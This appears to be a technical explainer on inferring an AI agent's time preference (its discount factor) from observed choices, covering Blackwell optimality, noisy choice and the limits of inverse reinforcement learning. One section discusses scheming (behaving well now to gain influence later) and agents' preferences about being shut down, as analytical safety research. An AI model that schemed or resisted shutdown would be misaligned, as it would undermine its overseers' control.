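# Inferring an agent's time preference from its behaviour

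## What an implied discount factor is and why it is measured

Time preference is how much an agent's valuation of an outcome depends on when it arrives. Most people would rather have a hundred dollars today than in a year, and many would accept somewhat less to have the money today. Since 1937, when Paul Samuelson proposed the discounted-utility model, economists have mostly expressed this tendency as a single number. In the model, a person gives each future period's well-being a weight, which shrinks at a constant rate the further off the period is. Samuelson doubted that people behave this way (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*), but the formula was simple and looked like compound interest, and economists adopted it almost at once. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards, uses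 the same formula.

An agent's implied discount factor is the discount factor that would have led to its observed choices. To infer time preference from behaviour, an observer records what the agent did and looks for this value. This reverses the usual procedure, which starts with a discount factor and works out the choices that follow from it.

### The discounted sum

In a sequential decision problem, an agent acts repeatedly, and each action affects what it faces next. At every step the agent is in some state, which for a shop might consist of its cash, stock and equipment, and it takes an action. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward function assigns a number to how much the agent values each state or action at the moment it occurs. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses an action in each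 state, and a trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions. An outside observer normally has only the trajectory, which does not include the rewards.

Write r₀ for the reward now, r₁ for the reward one step later, and so on. An agent that discounts in the standard way chooses its actions to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With γ = 0 the agent cares only about the present step, and with γ = 1 it does not mind waiting at all. The discount rate expresses the same quantity as a rate per period, 1/γ − 1. (Some reinforcement-learning texts use "discount rate" for γ itself, which causes a good deal of confusion between the fields.)

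Small differences in γ matter a lot when γ is close to 1:

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate per step | 11.1% | 1.0% |
| Horizon, 1/(1−γ) | 10 steps | 100 steps |
| Weight of a reward 10 steps away | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Weight of a reward 50 steps away | 0.005 | 0.61 |

The horizon in the table is the value to the agent of receiving a reward of 1 at every step for ever, starting now. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) calls this the effective horizon. It is a rough measure of how far ahead the agent looks, and rewards beyond it still count. For γ = 0.9, the horizon is 10 steps, but about 35% of the stream's value comes from the tenth step onwards.

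A discount factor also can't be interpreted without knowing the length of a step. If a step is a week, a γ of 0.99 implies steep discounting, because it compounds to 0.59 over a year, which is a discount rate of about 69% a year.

### An agent that declines to invest

Suppose the owner of a small business puts an AI agent in charge of it and tells the agent to maximise long-run value. The agent gets the chance to pay 10 now for an improvement that will earn the business 1 more every week, from next week on, for ever. Take a week as the step and money as the reward. The extra earnings are worth

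γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ)

and paying is right when this comes to at least 10. That rearranges to γ ≥ 10/11, or about 0.909. An agent with γ = 0.99 values the stream at 99 and should jump at the offer. With γ = 0.9 the stream is worth 9, and the agent should turn it down.

The agent turns it down.

If discounting is the whole explanation, the agent's γ is at most 0.909 a week, and its discount rate is at least 10% a week. At that rate, a reward a year away would carry less than one hundredth of the weight of a reward today. The owner, who asked for long-run value, has reason to suspect that the agent is pursuing something else, but also that impatience is the wrong explanation. A perfectly patient agent could refuse because it worked out the consequences for only a few weeks ahead, expects the business to close before the improvement pays for itself, or has a better use for the 10. It could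 also have learned in training to avoid outlays, or not value money in the way the calculation assumes.

Economists run the same calculation on household purchases. In an example from Frederick and colleagues, a person is indifferent between a cheap appliance and an efficient one that costs $100 more and saves $20 a year in electricity for ten years. At a discount rate of 15.1% a year, the ten years of savings are worth $100 today, so the implied γ is about 0.87 a year. This person's indifference gives a single value for γ, while the business agent's refusal gives only an upper limit, because it is consistent with every γ below 0.909.

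Taking the sooner reward points to a low γ only for some patterns of reward. Samiei and colleagues construct a small problem with two branches. The left one pays 10 at once. The right one pays nothing at first, then 50, then −50, so it is worth 50γ − 50γ². The right branch is better only when γ lies between about 0.28 and 0.72. A very impatient agent goes left because it heavily discounts the delayed 50, and a very patient agent also goes left because it gives nearly full weight to the loss that follows. The business example has a single threshold because the cost comes first and everything after it is a gain.

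### Discounting at a rate that changes

A single γ describes an agent only if each extra week of delay shrinks a reward's weight by the same proportion. Write D(k) for the weight, seen from now, of a reward k steps away. Three formulas cover most of the literature:

- Exponential discounting: D(k) = γᵏ.
- Hyperbolic discounting: D(k) = 1/(1 + αk), where a larger α means steeper discounting.
- Quasi-hyperbolic discounting: D(0) = 1, and D(k) = βγᵏ for every later step, with β between 0 and 1.

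Under the hyperbolic formula, the discount rate per period falls steadily as the delay grows. The quasi-hyperbolic formula simplifies this by applying one extra penalty, β, to everything that is not immediate and discounting exponentially from then on.

An agent whose discount rate falls with delay can change its mind as a date approaches. Frederick and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would also take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. No exponential discounter who values money in proportion to its amount can hold both preferences, because both choices depend on whether 100 is greater than 110γ. A hyperbolic discounter with α = 0.2 per day does hold both. Experimenters have observed such reversals in people and in pigeons.

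Older evidence that the rate falls with delay comes from questions about money. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much they would need later to match $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply annual rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. It is less clear how general this pattern is. When Frederick and colleagues compared published estimates across studies and left out those with delays of a year or less, the rate no longer fell with delay.

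The business agent's refusal implies a different upper limit on γ under each formula. Under the quasi-hyperbolic formula, the agent should pay when βγ/(1−γ) is at least 10, so for β = 0.7 the threshold rises from 0.909 to about 0.935. An agent with β = 0.7 and γ = 0.92 would therefore refuse to pay today. If asked today whether to pay 10 a month from now, it would agree, because the cost and the earnings would both be in the future. β would then apply to both and cancel, leaving the stream worth 11.5 times the weekly gain. When the month was up, the agent would refuse again.

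Under plain hyperbolic discounting, the weights shrink so slowly that their sum over an endless future is infinite, so the agent should pay 10, or any other price, however large α is. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) prove the continuous-time counterpart for a more general curve, in which the hyperbola is raised to a power. A steady stream of rewards then has a finite value only when that power exceeds 1. So an agent that refuses the investment while believing that the extra earnings will last forever is not a plain hyperbolic discounter.

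### Trained, stated, implied and pure

People use "the agent's discount factor" to mean at least four different things, and much of the difficulty in this subject comes from confusing them.

The trained γ is a setting that engineers choose when they train a system by reinforcement learning. Schultheis and colleagues list the usual reasons for using it. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end, it steers the system towards short paths that save time and energy, and it can represent the chance that the task stops. Engineers also tune it for performance. Samiei and colleagues trained agents to collect 40 rewards scattered over a grid, using ten settings of γ between 0.5 and 1, and judged them mainly by the reward they gathered over a whole episode (one run of the task from start to finish). The best setting was 0.938, a horizon of about 16 steps, when the rewards lay in tight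 clusters, and 0.969, about 32 steps, when they were more spread out. The 0.938 setting was fairly short-sighted, but it was chosen because it helped agents collect a large total, so it does not show how much anyone thinks later rewards are worth.

An agent's stated time preference is what it reports when asked. It may be a general claim, such as valuing next year's profit as highly as this year's, or a set of answers to hypothetical choices between less money sooner and more money later. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, put such questions to language models and found that the models discounted several times less steeply than people do, though the preference was unstable across contexts. A model could give very patient answers to such questions and still decline the improvement when it had a real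 budget to spend.

The implied discount factor is the γ that best reproduces what the agent did, given stated assumptions about its rewards, its beliefs and its planning. The figure of 0.909 above depends on assuming that the agent valued money in proportion to its amount, believed the earnings would last for ever, and added up the whole stream correctly. If any of these assumptions changes, the same refusal implies a different limit on γ, or no limit.

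Pure time preference is caring less about a reward only because it comes later, with risk, opportunity cost and planning limits set aside. Frederick and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between time discounting, which covers any reason to care less about a future consequence, and time preference, which is the narrower preference for having well-being now over having it later. The annual discount rates in the studies they reviewed ranged from −6% (a preference for waiting) to infinity, and the range did not narrow over the decades. They attribute this partly to differences in how researchers elicited the choices, and partly to the practice of combining every consideration that bears on a delayed reward into one rate. Because so many careful studies of people produced such different rates, a single rate inferred from an AI agent's accounts deserves some suspicion.

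All four could differ in the business agent. Its developer might have trained it with γ = 0.99 per action. It might say, when asked, that it is indifferent to delay, which amounts to γ = 1. Its refusal implies a weekly γ of at most 0.909. Its pure time preference could be zero if it declined only because it expected the owner to sell the business in the spring. The trained and implied figures can't be compared directly, because one is per action and the other per week. At a hundred actions a week, 0.99 per action compounds to 0.37 per week.

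### Why AI safety researchers care

Rios-Sialer and colleagues contrast a myopic system with one capable of scheming over long horizons, and point out that the two are dangerous in different ways. Scheming means, roughly, behaving well for now to pursue other aims later. Such a scheme resembles the business investment, because the agent gives something up now, for instance by following instructions it would rather ignore, and gains influence later.

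The same calculation applies when the gain is delayed, but the agent needs a higher γ to invest. Suppose the price is again 10 and the gain again 1 a week for ever, but the gain starts only after a year. The threshold for the weekly γ rises from 0.909 to about 0.974. An agent with γ = 0.95 would make the original investment but not the delayed one.

For this reason, several arguments about AI risk consider how far ahead an agent cares about outcomes. Joe Carlsmith's analysis of scheming treats goals that extend beyond a training episode as central. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out Elliott Thornley's theorem on shutdown, which concerns agents that prefer the outcome they expect if they keep running to the one they expect if they are switched off. The weight an agent gives to later rewards can change which of these it prefers.

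Whether a low implied discount factor is reassuring therefore depends on its cause. Suppose two agents both refuse the improvement, one because its γ really is 0.85 and the other because it has a γ of 0.99 but looks only nine weeks ahead. If both are given a better planner, the first will still refuse the improvement, but the second will accept it. Anyone who had relied on the second agent's short-sightedness to keep it from long-term schemes would lose that protection with the upgrade.

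## Finding the discount factors that fit when the reward is known

Suppose an observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and reward function of an agent's problem, but not how the agent discounts. The observer assumes for now that the agent discounts exponentially and makes no mistakes. The observer can then find the implied discount factor by trial and error, working out what an agent with each candidate γ would do and checking whether the real agent did it.

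### Testing the candidates

For each candidate γ, the steps are:

1. Find the optimal value of every state, meaning the largest discounted sum an agent can expect from there. The usual method, value iteration, starts from a guess for each state. It replaces each guess with the best that any action offers, counting the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and repeats until the guesses settle.
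2. Compute the Q-value of each action in each state. This is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, if the agent chooses optimally from then on.
3. Look at every state the agent visited. Keep the candidate if the agent always took an action with the highest Q-value, counting ties, and otherwise discard it.

The answer is the whole set of discount factors that fit the choices, and sometimes that set is very small. The person in the earlier example would wait a day for the extra $10 next month, but not today. Those choices fit only a daily γ of exactly 10/11, where both are ties, which is a good reason to suspect that the person doesn't discount exponentially.

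Discount factors closer to 1 take longer to test by value iteration. Each pass cuts the error to at most γ times what it was, so a thousandfold cut takes about 66 passes at γ = 0.9 and about 6,900 at γ = 0.999. An observer who knows the agent's whole policy can skip most of this work. *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) proves that a policy is optimal at a given γ exactly when no change at a single state would improve it. With 20 states and three actions in each, the observer therefore needs to compare the agent's policy with only 40 others, out of about 3.5 billion.

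Testing a grid of candidate discount factors also gives only approximate boundaries. In one example, Samiei and colleagues consider an agent choosing between a reward of 10 now and a reward of 200 four steps later. They tabulate the values at intervals of 0.1 and report that the choice switches at γ = 0.5, but solving 200γ⁴ = 10 gives γ ≈ 0.473. In small problems it is better to solve for the boundaries directly.

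### Why behaviour gives ranges

Fix one policy and let γ vary. The values of the states under that policy satisfy

v = r + γPv

where r lists the reward the policy earns in each state and P holds its transition probabilities. These are ordinary linear equations with one unknown per state, and solving them makes each value a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also a ratio of polynomials. It is therefore either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many.

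A finite problem has only finitely many policies that assign a fixed action to each state, so their ranking changes at only finitely many values of γ. These values divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, and one policy is optimal throughout each segment. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, state this result for agents that care only about expected reward and explain why the proof fails for risk-sensitive agents. Such an agent may do best by changing its rule as time passes, and there are infinitely many rules of that kind to compare.

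Within a segment, changing γ changes the values but not the agent's actions. An observer who sees only the actions can therefore infer only a range for γ, and seeing the agent repeat the same choice does not narrow that range.

There is an exception at the boundaries. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives an example of a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a sequential decision problem, with three actions. The first action is worth 1 whatever γ is, the second is worth 6γ − 8γ², and the third is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The second is best when γ is between 0.25 and 0.5, and the first is best everywhere else, except that the third ties with it at exactly 0.75. An agent that took the third action would reveal its γ exactly, but an agent with that γ would have no reason to choose the third action over the first.

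### A set with a gap

The surviving candidates need not lie next to each other. Suppose option A pays 4 now and 10 in two steps, while option B pays 13 in one step. A is better when

4 − 13γ + 10γ² > 0

The left side factors into (2γ − 1)(5γ − 4), so it is positive when γ is below 0.5 or above 0.8.

| γ | Value of A | Value of B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.90 | 3.90 | A |
| 0.5 | 6.50 | 6.50 | tie |
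| 0.65 | 8.23 | 8.45 | B |
| 0.8 | 10.40 | 10.40 | tie |
| 0.9 | 12.10 | 11.70 | A |

A very impatient agent chooses A for its immediate reward of 4. A very patient agent chooses A because its total reward of 14 is more than B's 13. Only agents in between choose B. Choosing A is therefore consistent with both great impatience and great patience, and any single-number summary is likely to mislead. For example, the midpoint between the two boundaries is a discount factor of 0.65, at which the agent would have chosen B.

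Because of the gap, a search that assumes a single threshold can also miss some of the discount factors that fit. An observer who finds that γ = 0.9 fits and γ = 0.6 does not might conclude that γ is at least 0.8 and never test 0.3, which fits too.

When the rewards are fixed in advance, Descartes' rule of signs quickly limits the number of boundaries. There can be no more boundaries than sign changes in the sequence of A's rewards minus B's at each step. Here the differences are 4, −13, 10, so there are at most two boundaries. A choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later has at most one. More complicated streams can have many more. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that for any odd number of segments, with boundaries anywhere, there is a problem in which the same two policies alternate as the optimal policy. In their construction, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and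 the other starts a stream of rewards. The discounted sum of the stream is a polynomial in γ, and they choose the rewards so that it equals 1 at exactly the desired boundaries.

One more choice, between 7 now and 10 in one step, is enough to settle the A-or-B case. The agent should wait only if γ is at least 0.7. So if an agent that chose A takes the 7, its γ is at most 0.5, and if it waits, its γ is at least 0.8.

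### Why a task cannot separate very patient agents

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every γ from some point up to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite problem has at least one. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones, so it marks the start of the segment nearest to 1. In the A-or-B choice it is 0.8. Agents with γ = 0.81, 0.99 and 0.9999 all choose A, so no amount of data from this choice can tell them apart.

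The threshold can be higher than the lowest γ from which a Blackwell-optimal action stays optimal. In the example with three actions, the first action is optimal for every γ from 0.5 upwards, but the threshold is 0.75 because another action ties with it there without being Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that others had often overlooked this difference.

Long delays move the threshold towards 1. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent that can stay where it is and collect a small reward ε at every step, or walk for H steps and then collect 1 at every step for ever. Staying is better when ε is greater than γᴴ. With ε = 0.01, the threshold is 0.63 for a walk of 10 steps, 0.955 for 100 steps and 0.995 for 1,000 steps. Denis calls any γ below the threshold myopic, so even 0.99 is myopic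 in the longest of these tasks. He presents this as a problem for engineers, who have to choose a γ for training without knowing where the threshold is. An observer can use a long walk to distinguish between agents that would all choose the short one.

Mathematicians have studied how close to 1 the threshold can get, mainly because solving a problem with a γ above it also gives a policy with the best long-run average reward. Their bounds also limit what an observer can learn about γ from a task of a given size.

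Grand-Clément and Petrik give an upper bound on the threshold that holds for any finite problem with rational rewards and probabilities. They write each crossing of two policies as a root of a polynomial, show that 1 is also a root, and use a number-theory theorem that limits how close two roots can be. The bound is extremely loose: for a problem with ten states, whole-number rewards between −10 and 10 and probabilities in tenths, it is less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ below 1. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) improves the exponent by a factor that grows with the number of states.

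Allamigeon and colleagues tightened it again by comparing only policies that differ at one state, which gives much smaller polynomials. They state their result as a discount rate. In a problem with n states, whole-number rewards no larger than W in size, and probabilities that are multiples of 1/M, the discount rate at the threshold is at least

1 / (4 · W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C)

where C is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 items, rounding down. In the ten-state problem this is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step.

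The worst case is close to that. Allamigeon and colleagues construct a problem of the same size whose threshold is a discount rate of at most about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The problem amounts to a lottery in which the agent can pay 19 now for a one-in-a-billion chance of an income of 1 per step for ever, and should do so only if its discount rate is almost zero.

The limits are much tighter for deterministic problems. If a deterministic problem has ten states and rewards between −10 and 10, the formula gives a discount rate of at least 1/18,480, or a γ of at most 0.99995. No such task can distinguish two agents whose γ values are both above 0.99995. For larger deterministic problems, the known upper and lower bounds remain far apart.

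### Choosing tasks that narrow the range

An observer who can set the tasks can place boundaries between the discount factors they want to tell apart. The simplest task offers a choice between an amount a now and a larger amount b after k steps, and its single boundary is at γ = (a/b)^(1/k). For example, the observer can separate γ = 0.99 from γ = 0.9999 by offering 37 now or 100 after 1,000 steps, which puts the boundary at about 0.999. An agent with γ = 0.99 values the delayed 100 at less than 0.01 and takes the 37, while an agent with γ = 0.9999 values it at about 90 and waits.

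The observer can then use each answer to choose the next question. If the observer always puts the boundary in the middle of the remaining range, ten answers narrow γ to an interval less than 0.001 wide. That is precise enough if γ is near 0.5, but near 1 the same width covers everything from 0.999 upwards, including discount rates that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. For patient agents, it is better to halve the range of the horizon, 1/(1−γ), on a logarithmic scale.

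An observer can estimate γ from an agent's choices at different prices as well as at different delays. An agent should pay p for an income of 1 per step, starting next step, when γ is at least p/(1+p). If the business owner in the earlier example offered the improvement at several prices and the agent paid 40 but not 50, the agent's weekly γ would lie between 0.976 and 0.980.

### When choices are noisy

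Real agents don't always take the best action, and the same agent may choose differently when it faces the same choice twice. A single slip would then eliminate the true γ under the procedure above. The usual remedy is softmax choice, in which the agent takes better actions more often. The probability of action a in state s is

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

where the sum runs over all the available actions. The temperature τ has the same units as the reward. Near zero, the agent almost always takes the best action, and at very high temperatures it chooses almost at random. Multiplying these probabilities over all the observed choices gives the likelihood, which the observer computes for every pair of γ and τ. The pairs with the highest likelihood fit best, and a confidence region around them replaces the set of surviving candidates.

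The difficulty is that γ and τ can make up for each other. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between 10 now and 12 in one step, and waits 70% of the time. Under the softmax formula, (12γ − 10)/τ must equal 0.847, the logarithm of 0.7/0.3. Many pairs satisfy this equation:

| γ | τ that gives 70% waiting | Predicted waiting if the later amount is 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.36 | 60% |
| 0.95 | 1.65 | 57% |
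| 0.90 | 0.94 | 47% |
| 0.85 | 0.24 | 6% |

A perfectly patient agent that chooses carelessly and a fairly impatient one that chooses carefully both wait 70% of the time. More repetitions would make the estimate of 70% more precise, but every row of the table would still fit. The observer learns only that γ is above 0.833, which a single noiseless choice would also have shown.

In the last column, changing the later amount to 11 gives a different prediction for each row, so a second set of choices can identify γ and τ together. The most useful amount is the one at which the agent chooses each option half the time. At this indifference point the two options have equal value, and the value of τ doesn't matter. If the agent is indifferent between 10 now and 11.1 in one step, γ is 0.9 at any temperature. The temperature determines only how quickly the proportion changes on either side of that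 point. Psychologists have long found indifference points in people and animals by adjusting one amount until the subject's choice flips.

Finding indifference points at several delays also makes the estimate of γ more precise and tests whether the agent discounts exponentially. Longer delays give more precision because the observer takes the k-th root for a k-step delay, which shrinks any error in the indifference amount. An observer who knows the amount to within 5% can place a true γ of 0.9 between about 0.86 and 0.95 with a one-step delay, and between 0.898 and 0.902 with a 20-step delay. To match 10 now, an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 should need 11.1 after one step, 16.9 after five and 82.3 after twenty. If the agent needs much less than 82.3 after twenty steps, its discount rate falls with delay and no single γ describes it.

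All of this assumes that τ is the same in every task. If the agent is more careless in longer or more complicated tasks, the indifference points still hold as long as its errors are equally likely in either direction, but estimates based on how often it chooses to wait at other points may be wrong.

Softmax can also make an ambiguity seem resolved when it isn't. Suppose the agent chooses A over B ten times out of ten. A's advantage is 4 at γ = 0 and 1 at γ = 1, so an agent with γ = 0 should choose B by mistake less often. With τ = 1, the ten choices are about 19 times as likely under γ = 0 as under γ = 1. With τ = 0.1, they are almost equally likely under both. The apparent evidence for impatience comes entirely from the assumed temperature. Offering the agent 7 now or 10 later would distinguish the two discount factors far more reliably.

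### Inferring a discount function from the moments of switching

Experimenters usually have to search for indifference points, but Schultheis and colleagues take them from the agent's own behaviour. An agent that acts in continuous time must value two actions equally at the moment it switches from one to the other, because the old action was better just before the switch and the new one is better just after. Each switch therefore gives an equation, whereas an ordinary choice gives only an inequality. With enough of these equations, an observer can estimate a whole discount function instead of a single γ.

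Their method assumes that the observer knows the reward function and how the state changes over time, and that the agent acts optimally. The discount function has a known form with unknown parameters. In their tests it is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/β₀)^α₀

which is the hyperbola raised to a power. Under this function the discount rate at time t is α₀/(β₀ + t), so it falls as time passes. The data are the times of the switches, the state at each one, and the actions before and after. The method then goes as follows:

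1. Pick trial values of α₀ and β₀.
2. Compute the optimal value of every state at every time. These values satisfy a differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which is the continuous-time counterpart of the rule behind value iteration. A neural network approximates the solution: the method samples random states and times, measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation, and adjusts the network to reduce the error.
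3. At each recorded switch, compute the values of the old and new actions. With the right parameters they would be equal, so square the difference and add up the squares over all the switches.
4. Work out how this total would change if α₀ or β₀ changed slightly. Changing them also changes the optimal values, so this step needs a second differential equation, which a second network solves.
5. Move the parameters in the direction that reduces the total, and repeat from step 2.

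Schultheis and colleagues tested the inference on two simulated problems. In the first, an agent with a bank account and a fluctuating interest rate decides at each moment whether to spend its income or invest it. In the second, the agent moves a point along a line, with a small penalty for moving, a small reward nearby and a large one further away. They simulated agents with known parameters from random starting states, recorded when each would switch, and added random noise to those times. They then computed the total from step 3 over a grid of parameter pairs, 11 by 11 for the bank account and 15 by 15 for the line. In both problems the total was low near the true pair, and the directions from step 4 mostly pointed towards that pair.

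This is a fairly easy test, because the simulated agents followed exactly the model that the method assumes. The results are maps of the grid, with no figure for how far the best estimate was from the truth. The method also needs exact switching times. Records of an AI agent's actions usually come in discrete steps, so they would show only that a switch happened between two steps. Schultheis and colleagues leave that case to future work.

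The agents in these tests also differ from the business agent that agrees to invest next month and then refuses. In the bank account problem, the simulated agent's discount rate falls as time passes from a fixed start, so it spends at first and invests later, a change it could have predicted from the beginning. An agent whose discount rate depends on the delay from the present measures that delay afresh at every decision, so it may abandon its own plans. Fitting a model with a fixed start to this kind of agent could give a misleading curve even if the switching times were perfect.

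The timing of the switches matters for the same reason that several delays do. An agent with α₀ = 10 and β₀ = 100 and one with α₀ = 20 and β₀ = 200 both start with a discount rate of 10% per unit of time. After 5 units their rates are 9.5% and 9.8%, which would be hard to tell apart with noisy data, and after 100 units they are 5% and 6.7%. An observer who records only early switches can estimate the initial discount rate but will learn little about how fast it falls.

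## Why behaviour alone does not fix the discount factor when the reward is unknown

The methods in the previous section all need the agent's reward function. An observer who doesn't know it can't recover the discount factor γ from behaviour alone, because for every value of γ some reward function would have produced the same choices.

An observer can explain the behaviour of an agent that makes no mistakes with a reward function that equals 1 whenever the agent does what the observer saw it do in that state, and 0 otherwise. The observed policy then earns 1 at every step. No policy can earn more, so the observed policy is optimal for every discount factor γ from 0 to 0.99.

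That reward function is silly, but plenty of sensible ones do the same job, and noisy choices don't remove the problem.

### The theorem and its proof

Econometricians encountered this problem in dynamic discrete choice models, which they fit to people's repeated choices among a few options, such as whether to retire this year. John Rust stated in 1994 that such models are generically not identified, meaning that different parameter values can produce the same choices. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, worked out how much more information is needed to identify them. In their model, the utility of each option is the sum of a part that depends on observable circumstances and a random shock that only the person choosing can see. The person also knows the true transition probabilities.

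Suppose the economist fixes the discount factor γ, the distribution of the shocks, and how much the person values one reference option now and next period. Magnac and Thesmar prove that, whatever the economist chose, exactly one set of utilities for the other options fits the data. Any γ in its range, including zero, therefore fits the data. Charles Manski had already shown that the choices of any forward-looking agent match those of some agent that ignores the future.

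Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a short proof for softmax choice. Write λ for the temperature (τ in the previous section) and π(a|s) for the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. In their version of softmax, the value of a state is a smoothed form of its highest Q-value:

V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

Now pick any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, pick any number V(s) for each state, and set

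r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. To check that this reward produces the observed behaviour, compute the Q-values. Each is the immediate reward plus γE[V(s′)], and the two terms containing γ cancel:

Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s)

Putting this into the formula for the value of a state gives V(s) + λ log Σ_a π(a|s). The probabilities sum to 1, so the logarithm is zero and this equals V(s). Putting the same Q-values into the softmax formula gives back π(a|s). Cao and colleagues also show that no other value function is consistent with this reward, so an agent with this reward and this γ would behave as the observer saw.

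The softmax agent in the previous section planned as if it would make no mistakes later. For any γ, we can keep that agent's Q-values, and so its behaviour, the same by setting each reward to the Q-value minus γ times the expected highest Q-value in the next state. Its behaviour therefore does not fix γ either.

More data would not help, because the proof starts from the exact choice probabilities, which an observer could learn only from infinite data. Those probabilities determine the differences between the Q-values in each state, but not how much of each Q-value is immediate reward. A change in the reward can therefore offset any change in γ.

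Cao and colleagues count how many numbers in the reward function remain free once the policy is known. With 20 states and three actions in each, the reward function consists of 60 numbers. The policy provides only 40 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves 20 free numbers, one per state, even when the observer knows γ.

Setting V(s) to zero everywhere gives the reward λ log π(a|s), which does not contain γ. An agent with this reward would behave identically at every discount factor, so γ could not be inferred from its behaviour. Cao and colleagues point out that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods, in effect assumes a constant value function. They conclude that many of these methods implicitly treat the agent as myopic.

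### A problem with two states

Suppose the business is either unimproved or improved. Each week in the unimproved state, the agent waits with probability 0.8 and buys the improvement with probability 0.2. Once improved, the business stays improved and the agent has nothing left to decide. Take λ = 1, and suppose the observer knows that the agent's reward is 0 for waiting and 1 for each improved week. The only unknown is the reward for buying, which includes the price and anything else the agent likes or dislikes about the purchase.

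| | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying | −1.39 | −8.38 |
| Value of the improved state | 1 | 10 |
| Value of the unimproved state | 0.22 | 2.23 |
| Q-value of waiting | 0 | 2.01 |
| Q-value of buying | −1.39 | 0.62 |
| Probability of waiting | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In both columns, waiting beats buying by 1.39, the logarithm of 0.8/0.2. With γ = 0, the agent mildly dislikes buying, gives no weight to the future gains, and occasionally buys out of carelessness. With γ = 0.9, it strongly dislikes buying, but the future gains nearly make up for it. Every other γ below 1 also fits the behaviour with some reward for buying, such as −78.3 at γ = 0.99. The observer therefore cannot determine γ at all, despite knowing every reward except this one.

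Both columns predict the same behaviour in the original problem, but they predict different behaviour when the problem changes. If the agent learned that an improved week would now be worth 2, the agent with γ = 0 would still buy 20% of the time, while the one with γ = 0.9 would buy about 63% of the time. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same conclusion for the standard models of choice. The ambiguity does no harm while the observer uses the inferred reward in the environment it came from, but that reward may not work in another.

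### A hidden cost in the business example

When the business agent refused the improvement, the owner concluded that its weekly γ was at most 0.909. Suppose its γ is really 0.95. It then values the extra earnings at 19, more than the price of 10, so it should accept. But suppose installing the improvement also has a drawback that the owner left out of the calculation, perhaps because it disrupts work the agent cares about, and the agent counts this drawback as equivalent to losing 10. The agent then weighs a gain of 19 against a total loss of 20, so it refuses.

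With a hidden cost of c, the agent refuses whenever

γ/(1−γ) < 10 + c

Even an agent with γ = 0.99 would refuse if c were more than 89. Accepting the offer doesn't prove that an agent is patient either. An agent with γ = 0.8 values the earnings at only 4, but it would still buy if having new equipment gave it a benefit of 6 or more.

Offering the improvement at many prices would not solve this problem, because the owner would learn only the difference between the value of the earnings and the hidden cost. Suppose the agent accepts at any price below 10 and refuses at any price above it. An agent with γ = 0.909 and no hidden cost would do this, and so would one with γ = 0.952 and a hidden cost of 10. To separate the value of the earnings from the hidden cost, the owner needs data or assumptions of another kind, such as an exclusion restriction.

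### Potential shaping

A hidden cost changes what the agent does at a given γ. Potential shaping is a way of changing the rewards that leaves behaviour at one particular γ exactly as it was. Choose any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state. Then add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced this in 1999 and proved that it preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. Over a whole trajectory, the agent gains γΦ(s′) on arriving in a state and loses Φ(s′) one step later on leaving it. Discounted by γ, the loss exactly cancels the gain. All that remains is −Φ at the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

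The effect is like offering the agent a loan at its own discount rate. An agent with γ = 0.95 doesn't care whether it receives 950 now and pays back 1,000 next week. With γ = 0.94 the loan is worth 10 to it, and with γ = 0.96 it costs 10. In general, if the observer shapes the rewards with γ but the agent discounts by γ′, the value of each trajectory changes by a further

(γ − γ′) × [Φ(s₁) + γ′Φ(s₂) + γ′²Φ(s₃) + …]

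where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states it passes through. However close γ and γ′ are, a large enough potential can make this term bigger than all the other rewards.

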